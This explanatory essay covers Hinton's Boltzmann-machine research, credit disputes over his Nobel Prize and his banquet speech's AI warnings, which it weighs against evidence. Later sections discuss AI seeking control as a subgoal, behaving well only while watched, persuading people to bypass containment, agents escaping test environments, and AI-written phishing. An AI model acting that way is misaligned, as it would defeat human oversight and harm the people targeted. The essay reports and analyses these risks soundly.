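Learning from a single reconstruction worked partly because the learning signal is less noisy. Dreams can come from anywhere in the network's range, but a reconstruction stays close to its own image, so much of the noise cancels when the two are compared. The drawback is that the network may give a high probability to images far from any training example, and a single reconstruction will never reach them.

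The method made it feasible to train networks on real images. In the 2002 article, Hinton trained a network with 256 visible and 500 hidden neurons on 8,000 handwritten digits in ten hours, on an ordinary workstation of the time. When he used a separate network for each of the ten digits to classify new images, the error rate was 1.1%, compared with 5.1% for a simple method that finds the most similar training image. He acknowledged that the 1.1% somewhat understated the true error rate, because he had chosen the design that did best on the test images.

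### Stacking the layers

A single layer of hidden neurons can detect that certain pixels go together, but recognising objects requires features built from other features. Contrastive divergence fails to train several layers at once, because the hidden neurons then take far too long to settle, even when an image is present. Backpropagation could in principle train many layers, but Hinton wrote in *Learning multiple layers of representation* that it needed labelled data and did not work well in deep networks.

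The solution was to train one layer at a time. The first restricted Boltzmann machine learns from images. Its hidden neurons' activities then serve as the data for a second machine, which learns how the first layer's features go together, and further layers are trained the same way. Researchers then use the connections only in the upward direction, add a final layer for the answer, such as "cat" or "dog", and train the whole stack with backpropagation. The first stage, which uses unlabelled data, is called pre-training, and the second, which uses labelled data, is called fine-tuning.

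In the Singju Post's transcript of the lecture, Hinton gives two benefits of the stack. It learns faster than a network with random weights because it starts with sensible features. It also does better on new examples because most of what it learns comes from the data rather than the labels. A label that picks one of ten digits carries at most about 3.3 bits of information, while an image with hundreds of pixels can carry far more.

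*A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) gave the procedure a mathematical basis by showing that adding a layer in the right way improves a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the data, though not necessarily the log-likelihood itself. The proof assumes exact learning and layers of equal size, but the paper's experiment used approximate learning and three hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 neurons, with about 1.7 million weights in total.

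On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, this network made 125 mistakes. Support vector machines, the leading rival method, made 140, and the best networks trained with backpropagation alone and not tailored to images made 150. The margin over support vector machines is small enough that chance might explain it, but researchers were impressed that a deep network had won at all. Hinton and colleagues fine-tuned this network with a method related to the wake and sleep phases, but the combination with backpropagation that Hinton described in Stockholm became standard soon afterwards.

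### Film ratings and speech

The lecture's first practical example was a competition in which Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. In 2007, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, Andriy Mnih and Hinton applied restricted Boltzmann machines to the competition's 100 million ratings. They combined the machines with matrix factorisation, a more conventional technique, and beat Netflix's system by more than 6%. The team that won in 2009 used both techniques among many others. Netflix's engineers reported in 2012 that the typical error was 0.899 stars for the Boltzmann machines alone, 0.891 for matrix factorisation alone and 0.88 for a blend, and that the company had put both into service. The example supports Hinton's claim that the machines were useful in combination, but they were not the best single method and were not stacked.

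Speech was the more important case. In 2009, Hinton's students Abdel-rahman Mohamed and George Dahl trained a stack to recognise phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, in a standard set of recordings of American English. In a paper with Hinton, they reported an error rate of 23.0%, against 24.4% for the best earlier system in their comparison. The gain was modest and the test was small, but two students using a general method had beaten systems that specialists had refined for decades.

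Members of the group then took the technique to the large speech laboratories. In 2012, researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published a joint overview, *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*. On Google's voice input, a pre-trained network with four hidden layers got 12.3% of words wrong, while the existing system got 16.0% wrong, though it had learned from much more speech. According to the lecture, Google put such systems into production the same year, and they made speech recognition on Android phones significantly better.

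### Historical enzymes

Hinton then said that nobody uses restricted Boltzmann machines for this purpose any more. Once researchers had seen that deep networks could work, they found other ways to set the initial weights. He called the machines "historical enzymes", because enzymes help a reaction along but are not part of the product.

The joint speech paper supports the first half of the comparison. On the phoneme test, a six-layer network had an error rate of 23.4% when it started from random weights and 22.4% when it was pre-trained. Even without pre-training, the network would have beaten the older systems. Pre-training mattered far more in other networks. In one of Hinton's experiments from 2006, a very deep network with random initial weights learned only to produce the average of its training images, whereas a pre-trained one could reproduce the images almost perfectly.

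Several things made pre-training unnecessary. In 2010, Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio worked out how large the random starting weights should be for signals to pass through many layers without fading or exploding. Researchers also adopted rectified linear neurons, which output zero for a negative input and the input itself otherwise, so the error signal does not shrink as it passes back through an active neuron. Graphics processors made long training runs practical, and large labelled datasets reduced the need to learn from unlabelled data.

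The 2012 breakthrough in image recognition did not use Boltzmann machines. Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained their network, later known as AlexNet, with backpropagation from random weights on 1.2 million labelled photographs. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. They wrote that they had left out pre-training for simplicity, although they expected it to help. AlexNet was still indirectly connected to Boltzmann machines through its rectified linear neurons. For these, the AlexNet paper cites earlier work in which Vinod Nair and Hinton had used such neurons to improve restricted Boltzmann machines.

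The enzyme may have sped up deep learning without being necessary for it. The Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) points out that American banks were already reading cheques in the mid-1990s with multilayered networks trained by backpropagation. Those networks needed fewer connections because they looked at small patches of the image, whereas many researchers thought densely connected multilayered networks were impossible to train. In 2010, Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland, among them Jürgen Schmidhuber, trained large dense networks with plain backpropagation on graphics processors and reached an error rate of 0.35% on the digit test. This suggests that deep learning would have arrived within a few years even without the enzyme, although by then the results of 2006 had already persuaded others to try.

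Large language models learn by backpropagation. They contain no Boltzmann machines and do not need to settle to thermal equilibrium. But they follow the same two-stage recipe, in which a network first learns from a mass of unlabelled material and then receives further training for particular tasks. The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities for the next word is also the Boltzmann distribution, including a "temperature", though it is much older than Hinton's work. The physicists Wang and Zhang trace a line of ideas from models of magnets through Boltzmann machines to today's generative models, but the working parts of current systems come more from backpropagation, which the lecture mentioned mainly for contrast.

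### Unlearning during sleep

Hinton ended with the part of the theory he has not given up, the idea that the brain learns while awake and unlearns while asleep. This idea is as old as the Boltzmann machine. In 1983, Francis Crick, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, and Graeme Mitchison proposed that dreaming sleep weakens unwanted patterns of activity in the brain. In the same issue of *Nature*, Hopfield and two colleagues reported testing a similar process in a Hopfield network. They let the network settle from random starting points and slightly weakened whatever pattern it reached. This removed many of the false memories that such networks acquire and reduced the differences in how easily the real ones could be recalled.

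The evidence from brains is mixed. Luisa de Vivo and colleagues reported in 2017 that the contact areas between neurons in the cortex of mice were about 18% smaller after sleep than after waking. That fits Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli's theory that sleep weakens connections that grew during the day. But Guang Yang and colleagues found in 2014 that sleep after learning a new movement helps mice form new connections. Hinton's proposal is also more specific than general weakening, because it predicts that connections weaken between neurons that are active together in dreams, and that without sleep these connections would grow out of control. Neither team tested these predictions.

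The success of contrastive divergence does not support the hypothesis, because the method does its unlearning straight after each image and needs no sleep. Hinton returned to the question in 2022 with another alternative to backpropagation, the forward-forward algorithm, in which each layer learns to respond strongly to real data and weakly to false data. He had reported in a draft that the two kinds of learning could take place in long separate periods, like day and night, but in the later version he wrote that he could not repeat the result and suspected a bug. In his view, the most important open question about the algorithm as a model of the brain is whether the two kinds of learning can be separated. His optimism in Stockholm was therefore a hunch, as he made clear at the time.

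### Is it physics?

The award surprised many physicists, and some objected. On the day of the announcement, Jonathan Pritchard, an astrophysicist at Imperial College London, wrote that he found it hard to see a physics discovery in the work.

The Nobel Committee for Physics had prepared two arguments for counting the work as physics. The first is that the ideas came from physics. The sum that determines whether a neuron turns on has the same form as the formula for the magnetic field acting on an atom in a solid, and a network's energy has the same form as a magnet's. The second is that neural networks are useful in physics, from the search for the Higgs particle to a map of the Milky Way in neutrinos. The second argument is weaker, since physicists also depend on a lot of statistics and software that nobody would call physics.

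The argument that this work counts as physics because it came from physics is strong for Hopfield, a physicist who knew how physicists used these equations for magnets, and for the original Boltzmann machine. Cambridge Blog's *Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) concludes from it that the prize simply recognises work in statistical physics. *Moving boundaries* (2024), an appreciation of Hopfield, notes that even some of the founding papers on perceptrons, the neural networks of the 1950s and 1960s, appeared in a leading physics journal. But the argument is weaker for later work. Stacking still relies on an energy function, but backpropagation, which the committee also counted among Hinton's achievements, did not come from the physics of magnets.

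In *About that Nobel Prize in Physics…*, the philosopher Peter Ludlow is happy for computer scientists to win the physics prize, but he complains that its publicity overstated the role of Boltzmann machines in large language models. Hinton's view on that point is similar, given what he said about enzymes.

### Who should have had the credit?

Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who helped invent an influential network for speech and text, was the harshest critic. In his December 2024 report *A Nobel Prize for Plagiarism*, he argued that the laureates had republished other people's methods without crediting them. Shun-ichi Amari had described a learning network of Hopfield's type in 1972, ten years before Hopfield. Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa had trained networks with several layers in Ukraine in 1965. Schmidhuber himself had used pre-training in 1991.

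The committee had already answered some of this in its background paper. It cited Amari's article, although only as one of six references for a single sentence, and did not mention Ivakhnenko. It wrote that David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams "reinvented" backpropagation in 1986, cited earlier versions by Seppo Linnainmaa and Paul Werbos, and credited the three mainly with showing what hidden neurons could learn with it. When Schmidhuber attacked another of Hinton's awards in 2020, Hinton said that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation, and that he and his co-authors had not known its history when they first published.

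Schmidhuber is right about several of the dates, and Amari deserved more than a place in a list. But an earlier publication does not show that the later authors copied it, and "plagiarism" requires copying. None of the earlier methods he lists is the learning rule with wake and sleep phases, the subject of the lecture.

Paul Smolensky's claim is simpler, because Hinton has accepted it in print. Smolensky described the restricted machine in 1986 under the name "harmonium", and Hinton wrote in a 2002 article that Smolensky had introduced it. In the transcript of the lecture, Hinton describes removing connections as his own realisation and does not mention Smolensky. The committee's account also omits him. Hinton's technical report of 2000 introduced contrastive divergence, a fast way to train the network Smolensky had already designed. A listener in Stockholm could easily have thought that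 Hinton invented both the network and the training method.

Of Hinton's colleagues, Sejnowski has the best claim to a share of the prize money, but he has not asked for one. Hinton said in the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* that the two had contributed equally to the theory of Boltzmann machines, and that neither would have come up with it without the other. In the 1980s they had agreed to split the money if only one of them won a Nobel Prize for it, so Hinton asked where to send Sejnowski's half. Sejnowski refused it because the award also covered later work in which he had been less involved. Hinton gave half of his own share to an organisation that trains people in Canada's indigenous communities to produce safe drinking water. He used the other half to fund a prize in Sejnowski's name for young researchers with "crazy theories of how the brain works".

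Up to three people can share a Nobel Prize, so there was room for Sejnowski. Hinton said he was not complaining, but that Sejnowski "could easily have been the third person".

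## What did the banquet speech warn of?

In his banquet speech, Hinton praised AI, listed ways in which people misuse it, and ended with the danger that people will lose control of it. He gave each subject about a third of the speech, which had 13 sentences, about 250 words, after a formal greeting. He did not mention Sejnowski, Boltzmann machines or any of his own research. The full text appears in *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing "short-term profits"*, an article on the Canadian technology news site BetaKit.

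### A benefit with a condition

Hinton began by saying that the Nobel committees for physics and chemistry had both recognised "a new form of Artificial Intelligence" that year, one that learns with neural networks. He did not mention his own part in it. Part of the chemistry prize went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, whose program AlphaFold2 predicts the shapes of proteins.

He said this kind of AI "excels at modeling human intuition rather than human reasoning". He had explained the difference in November 2023 on *The New Yorker*'s radio programme. An experienced doctor can often look at a patient and know what is wrong without working through any steps, and a chess grandmaster sees a good move in the same way. Neural networks let computers learn such intuitions. He did not rule out that they could also reason. Six days before the banquet, at AI Sweden's event, he said that nothing crucial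 was missing for human-level AI, and that systems that run out of training data could use reasoning to generate more.

He predicted that AI assistants would raise productivity in almost every industry, which would be "a wonderful advance for all humanity" if people could share the benefits equally. But in the interview of 6 December (*Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*), he said that people do not share such gains equally, since some lose their jobs while others get rich, and that it was "not clear what to do" about it. His worry was about the people who would end up worse off. Taken literally, his condition is stricter than it needs to be, because everybody could be better off even with unequal shares.

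### Harms that exist and harms that may come

Hinton named three harms that AI was already causing. It had created "divisive echo-chambers" by offering people content that makes them indignant. He presumably meant the programs that choose what people see on social networks, which are older than chatbots. Authoritarian governments were using AI for mass surveillance, and criminals were using it for phishing, sending fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. The speech contains no figures, but in the interview he had said that phishing attacks rose by 1,200% in the previous year, "probably largely" because of large language models.

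He was more careful about the near future, saying only that people "may" use AI to create new viruses and weapons "that decide by themselves who to kill or maim". He had told the interviewer that designing something like Covid would soon be relatively easy, so that "one crazy person can cause endless chaos". The weapons are a borderline case of misuse, since each would choose its own targets, but Hinton includes them because people decide to build and deploy them.

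Hinton gave three lists of dangers within five days. The middle column below comes from Coconote's transcript of *Nobel Minds*, a television discussion he recorded the day before the banquet.

| Danger | Interview, 6 December | *Nobel Minds*, 9 December | Banquet speech, 10 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs and inequality | Yes | No | Only as a condition of the benefit |
| Echo chambers | No | No | Yes |
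| Surveillance | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phishing and other cybercrime | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fake videos | Yes | Yes | No |
| New viruses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | No | Yes | Yes |
| Biased decisions | Yes | No | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hinton unsurprisingly left out bias, which worries him less than the other risks. His omission of fake videos is harder to explain, since he had said they were already corrupting elections. But the speech was short, so we would not read much into this.

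All these risks, he said, "require urgent and forceful attention from governments and international organizations". At the award ceremony that afternoon, Astrid Söderbergh Widding, chair of the board of the Nobel Foundation, had already said that only "truthful, rule-based international collaboration" could manage the consequences of AI and genetic technologies.

Governments cause some of the harms on Hinton's list, including those from surveillance and weapons. In *Nobel Minds* he said that all the big defence departments were developing lethal autonomous weapons and had "no intention of not doing it", and that the European Union's rules on AI exempt military uses. He expected collaboration against the short-term risks to be very hard. He was more hopeful about preventing an AI takeover, because no government wants one. He said the Chinese Communist Party, for example, wants to be in control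 itself. At the banquet, however, his only call to governments concerned the short-term risks, where he thought they were least likely to agree.

### Beings more intelligent than people

Hinton then warned of "a longer term existential threat", meaning a threat to humanity's survival, that "will arise when we create digital beings" more intelligent than people. He said "when" rather than "if", but gave no date.

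In the interview four days earlier, he had given a 50% chance that AI would become smarter than people in 4 to 19 years, or between late 2028 and late 2043. His range a year before had been 5 to 20 years, so the calendar dates had not changed. He seems to have put most of the remaining probability after 2043, since he said it might take much longer and that it was "just possible" it would be a bit sooner.

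He was more confident that it would happen at all. He told the interviewer that leading researchers hardly disagree that it will, "unless of course we blow ourselves up". Hetzner (2024), in *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton, says he's proud*, quotes a more cautious version from a press briefing on 8 October, the day the prize was announced, when Hinton said that "quite a few good researchers" expected it within 20 years. In both cases Hinton was reporting expert opinion. Hassabis, one of the experts he had in mind, said in *Nobel Minds* that the systems of 2024 were still "pretty weak" at planning and reasoning, but he too expected them to improve rapidly.

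Hinton told the banquet guests, "We have no idea whether we can stay in control." He didn't have time to explain why, but he gave two reasons in the interview.

One problem is the lack of precedents for a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. The only good example Hinton knows of is a baby controlling its mother. That is not very reassuring, because the two do not differ much in intelligence and the mother is "wired so that she can't stand the baby crying", as he told The Spectator Australia. A superintelligence, an AI more capable than the most capable people, would be much further ahead of us, and nothing would make it care about people unless somebody found out how to build that in.

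Another laureate objected in *Nobel Minds* that people have always made things that surpass them, such as cars, planes and calculating machines, and have not been troubled by it. The host replied that a human pilot still sits in the cockpit. The host's point seems right to us, because a plane is faster than a person but does not pursue aims of its own. A better objection to Hinton's comparison is that his examples come from nature, where the more intelligent animal already has its own interests, whereas the builders of an AI system have some influence over what it will try to do.

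Hinton's other reason addresses this objection. Nobody programs the finished network, so its builders do not know exactly how it will work. He added that companies train the big chatbots on all the data they can get, including the diaries of serial killers, which nobody would use to teach a child to read. This is a good argument against the claim that builders can guarantee control, but it does not show that they have no influence. Hinton himself thinks builders influence a network mainly by training it on examples of good behaviour.

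The two reasons together support uncertainty, which is all he claimed. This fits his view that it is "crazy" to be sure of either outcome. However, "no idea" expresses a little more uncertainty than his usual position. He gave no probability at the banquet, but he has often put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10% to 20%, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame*.

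### What was the evidence about companies?

Hinton next said that "we now have evidence" that if companies "motivated by short-term profits" create these beings, "our safety will not be the top priority". He did not say what the evidence was, but he was probably thinking of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

On 8 October, in a telephone interview with the Nobel Prize website, Hinton said that governments should force the big companies to spend much more on safety research, so that "companies like OpenAI can't just put safety research on the back burner". At the press briefing the same day, he said he was proud that one of his students had fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Asked why, he said that Altman had turned out to be "much less concerned with safety than with profits". The student was Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of AlexNet, who sat on OpenAI's board when it dismissed Altman in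 November 2023, though Altman returned within days.

Sutskever also co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI more intelligent than people. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people who knew the team's work and reported that the team never received anything close to this and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more. In May 2024 Sutskever left, his co-leader Jan Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

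This is fairly strong evidence that one company gave safety research less than it had promised. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike complained under his own name that his team had struggled for computing power. However, one source said nobody had ever settled how to calculate the 20%. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that they needed to keep improving their safety work to match each new model, with more emphasis on testing models under development than on theory about future ones.

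The inference from OpenAI to AI companies in general is weaker. Hinton had told The Spectator Australia that Google behaved very responsibly by not releasing its chatbots, and he blamed Microsoft for forcing a market war. If he was right, the problem was competition more than one chief executive's character. He has since told Rogelberg that the companies' owners pursue research for short-term profits, while the researchers follow their curiosity about small problems, such as how to make a computer recognise things in images. Fortune has also quoted him as saying that the big companies were lobbying for less regulation when there was hardly any.

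Hinton's claim, as he worded it at the banquet, is close to true by definition, because a company motivated by short-term profit has a top priority other than safety. He left his listeners to judge whether the companies most likely to build superintelligence are of this kind. Even if they are, a company that cares mainly about profit may still make a safe product if its customers demand it or the law requires it. This is presumably why Hinton wanted governments to apply pressure. Soon after the speech, he also opposed OpenAI's plan to end its non-profit parent's total control of the business, The Logic reported.

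### What would it mean for a machine to want control?

Hinton asked for research on "how to prevent these new beings from wanting to take control". "Wanting" might mean a conscious desire, or it might only describe what a system does. In the 2023 radio interview, he gave the example of a chess computer. It has no ego that thinks "I want to win", he said, but "it's wired up in such a way that it's trying to win". It chooses moves that lead towards winning, and when its opponent blocks one plan, it finds another. Hinton concluded that it is wrong to say such systems have no goals or intentions.

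He also explained how a system could come to seek control without anybody giving it that goal. An effective system has to create sub-goals, just as somebody who wants to fly to the United States first needs to get to an airport. Some sub-goals, such as to "get more control", are useful for almost any purpose. A capable system would work this out, and might then decide that the best way to do its task is to stop people from interfering. In *Nobel Minds* he said the systems may find that they can better achieve the goals people gave them "if they just brush us aside".

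This argument does not depend on AI being hateful, ambitious or conscious, and Hinton still makes it. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", though its main goal is whatever people have given it. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel made a similar point in August 2026, after AI agents had escaped from their test environments and broken into other systems. He told Egan, in the CNN report *Godfather of AI*, that the models are amoral rather than evil and are "just trying to complete their goals".

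So "wanting to take control" is mostly a claim about behaviour, best understood as covering what a system would do if it had the chance as well as what it has done so far. In the December interview Hinton mentioned the "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleanly only during emissions tests. He said people behave differently when they realise that someone is measuring their prejudice, and he thought this made bias easier to measure in AI than in people. But a system that pursues a goal and understands its situation could have a reason to behave well for as long as people can stop it.

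Hinton asked how to stop the beings from wanting control, rather than from taking it, because he does not believe that people can contain something much more intelligent than themselves. In 2023 he said it was no use cutting an AI system off from levers and buttons, because it could persuade people to press them. By August 2026, Egan reports, he was proposing to make AI systems "care about us more than they care about themselves". If he is right about containment, research on the systems' aims matters most in the long run. Even so, his request seems too narrow. Monitoring and containment could still work on systems that are not yet much more capable than people, and might give researchers time to solve the harder problem.

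### Does the conclusion follow?

Hinton's argument about loss of control has four steps:

1. People will create AI that is more intelligent than they are.
2. Nobody knows whether people can stay in control of it.
3. Companies driven by short-term profit will not put safety first when they build it.
4. People therefore urgently need research on how to keep such AI from wanting control.

The conclusion needs some premises he did not state. One is that losing control would be a disaster. He assumed this when he used the word "existential", but a more intelligent being in charge might treat people well, as most mothers treat their babies. Another is that research has a reasonable chance of success, which Hinton has never promised. In the October telephone interview, he compared AI with climate change, where everybody knows the remedy is to stop burning carbon and only the political will is missing.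 He had no such "simple recipe" for AI. His word "urgently" also depends on the timeline he left out.

Given these premises, the conclusion is modest. It does not depend on a takeover being likely, because even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a great deal of research. Someone who thinks people are the greater danger can also accept this conclusion. One of the economics laureates said in *Nobel Minds* that he would worry about "those people controlling AI before AI itself turning on us". He was disagreeing about which danger should come first, and Hinton himself had called the short-term risks "much more urgent" in the same discussion.

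The argument is weakest where it relies on companies to use the safety research. If they do not put safety first, they may ignore the findings unless somebody makes them act on them. Hinton knew this. At the October press briefing, according to the University of Toronto's *In his words*, he said that many of the best young researchers should work on AI safety and that governments should force large companies to provide the computing power. In his banquet speech, he called for the research but did not call for governments to compel companies.

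His last sentence was "They are no longer science fiction." He presumably meant that such beings had become a realistic prospect, not that they already existed, since he had just said that the threat would arise "when we create" them.

### What Hinton left out

Hinton never said "I" in the speech. He said "we" five times, and the word covers both the people who create the new beings and the people who may lose control of them. This makes the problem everyone's, but it leaves out that Hinton had done more than most to bring it about. He expressed no regret, although he had touched on regret in the interview four days before. Nor did he discuss his career contributions, although Longterm Wiki's reference page *Geoffrey Hinton Nobel Prize Acceptance Speech (2024)* describes him as reflecting on them.

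He thanked nobody either, although a caption on the Nobel Prize website calls the talk his "speech of thanks". He had given his thanks on 8 October, when he named Sejnowski and David Rumelhart as his main mentors and praised his students as "much cleverer than me". Laureates have a lot of freedom in whom they thank. According to Nobel Prize Monthly, the chemist Ada Yonath thanked only one person in 2009, the driver who had taken her around Stockholm.

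Hinton did not call for a pause in AI development. In 2023 he had told *The New Yorker* that it was "not unreasonable" to think AI was not worth the risk, but that nobody was going to stop it because countries compete, AI is too useful in medicine, and autonomous weapons promise too great an advantage. He said then that "smart young people" should think hard about whether it is possible to prevent AI from ever wanting to take over, and he asked for almost exactly the same thing in Stockholm.

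## How well have the speech's warnings held up?

Hinton was right that authoritarian governments use AI for surveillance and that criminals use it for phishing. His claim about echo chambers was too strong. Nobody is known to have made a dangerous virus with AI. Weapons that can choose their own targets exist, but there is little public evidence that they have killed people without human approval. In 2026, AI agents escaped their tests and broke into other organisations' computers. People therefore don't fully control present systems, but these incidents don't settle whether people could control a superintelligence.

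### Echo chambers

Hinton's claim that AI offers people content that makes them indignant has good support. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking program chose for each of 806 users with the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order. The program's choices expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24). A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary, and half of one is a noticeable difference. Users felt worse about their political opponents after reading the program's choices, and they did not prefer the political tweets it had picked.

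In an echo chamber, people also hear little except their own side. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used data on every active adult Facebook user in the United States in 2020. The typical user got 50% of what they saw from politically like-minded sources and 15% from sources on the other side. A fifth of users got more than three quarters from like-minded sources, and political content made up only about 7% of what the typical user saw. Most Facebook users therefore saw more from their own side but still saw some content from other sources.

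The hardest question is whether feeds make people more hostile to each other, and several teams have tested this by changing real users' feeds. During the 2020 election, academics ran several such experiments in collaboration with Facebook's owner, Meta. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content, while other teams replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one (CSMaP, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*) or removed reshared posts (Princeton SPIA, 2023). In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues worked without the platform, using a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down on X, formerly Twitter.

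Two large experiments have appeared since the speech. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid people to use either X's ranked feed or its chronological one. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings that favour constructive posts or add reliable news. Most of the teams asked people to rate their feelings about a political party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

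| Experiment | Users | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on hostility between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 on Facebook | A third less like-minded content | 3 months | None detected |
| CSMaP | Facebook and Instagram | Chronological order | 3 months | None detected |
| Princeton SPIA | 23,000 on Facebook | No reshared posts | 3 months | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 727 on X | Hostile posts moved down | 7 days | Other party rated 2.1 degrees warmer |
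| Piccardi and colleagues | 529 on X | Hostile posts added | 7 days | Other party rated 2.5 degrees colder |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 on X | Ranking switched on or off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 on Facebook, X and Reddit | More constructive posts or news | 6 months | Gap between own and other party 1.5 degrees smaller |

One weakness of the 2020 experiments as a test of Hinton's claim is that taking an algorithm away for three months may not undo what it did over many years. Gauthier and colleagues found this kind of lasting effect. Switching the ranked feed on moved people's opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations, but switching it off did not shift them, partly because the feed had led people to follow conservative activists and they kept following them after it was gone. Even switching the feed on, however,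 did not make people like the other party less.

The experiments that did find an effect changed the tone of the posts people saw rather than their political side. This supports Hinton's idea that indignation is what matters, although the effects are small. Stray and colleagues say hostility between American parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the 1.5-degree effect they found equals two or three years of that trend. They expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, since their extension worked only on desktop computers. They and Piccardi's team also used language models to identify the posts, so AI can reduce the harm as well as cause it. The evidence supports a more modest claim than Hinton's, that AI spreads indignation and makes division slightly worse.

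### Surveillance

The best evidence on surveillance comes from China and was already available when Hinton spoke. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared 9,267 episodes of political unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts. After unrest, local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI, and these purchases reduced later unrest. The purchases also helped the AI industry innovate, so repression and technical progress supported each other.

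Governments outside China also use AI for surveillance. In March 2023 Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that facial recognition had helped police detain hundreds of protesters in Moscow. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment counted at least 75 countries that used AI for surveillance, including about half of the advanced democracies.

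Most of that was image recognition. Chatbots can also read and summarise what people write, which used to take many officials. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users had worked on a tool for monitoring protests against China in Western countries. In October it reported banning more users, who had apparent links to Chinese government bodies and had asked for help with proposals to monitor social media on a large scale. These reports are better evidence of intent than of results, and nobody has yet measured the effect of language models on dissent as carefully as Beraja and colleagues measured the effect of cameras. Hinton was right that the surveillance was happening, which is all he claimed.

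### Phishing and the 1,200%

Hinton named no source for his figure of 1,200% in the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. It probably comes from SlashNext, a company that sells protection against phishing. SlashNext (2023) announced that malicious phishing emails had risen 1,265% between the last quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2023, and its chief executive said it was no coincidence that ChatGPT had come out at the start of that period. The size and dates of the increase both fit Hinton's claim, but he has not confirmed the link.

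The figure is weak evidence. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on SlashNext's 2023 report on phishing* (2023) points out that SlashNext did not disclose how many emails it had examined. An outsider therefore can't tell how much of the increase came from criminals sending more phishing emails and how much from the company finding more of them. By May 2024 SlashNext had raised its figure to a 4,151% increase since the launch of ChatGPT, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *SlashNext report shows 341% increase in BEC and advanced phishing attacks* (2024).

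A broader count of phishing fell over the period in which SlashNext reported its increase. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association with more than 2,200 members, counts the fake websites that phishing emails link to. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* for the last quarter of 2022 gives 1,350,037 of them, and APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2023) gives 999,956 for the third quarter of 2023, a fall of 26%. The number of different subject lines in reported phishing emails also fell, from at least 74,000 a month to about 32,000. If criminals had been using chatbots to write a fresh email for every victim, that number would probably have risen. Both counts depend on what people report, so they may miss some of the change, but they make a thirteenfold increase in phishing as a whole very hard to believe.

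A trial published a few days before the banquet is better evidence that AI helps criminals with phishing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 101 volunteers, mostly from universities, to four groups and sent each group a different kind of email.

| Email | Share who clicked the link |
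|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI without human help | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

With only about 25 people in a group, the true rates could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower. A click is also less serious than handing over a password. The comparison was uneven too, because the AI researched each person separately while the experts wrote one email for their whole group. But this difference also makes the result important, because it would be too expensive for human experts to research thousands of strangers, whereas a program can do it cheaply. Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large.

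Later evidence supports this. Heiding and Lermen's *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) reports that AI-written emails deceived 11% of 108 older volunteers. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) describes hundreds of real attacks in which the security firm Huntress never saw the same message twice, which suggests that AI had written them individually. Huntress also reported that one type of phishing rose 1,380% within a few months, but this figure deserves the same caution as SlashNext's.

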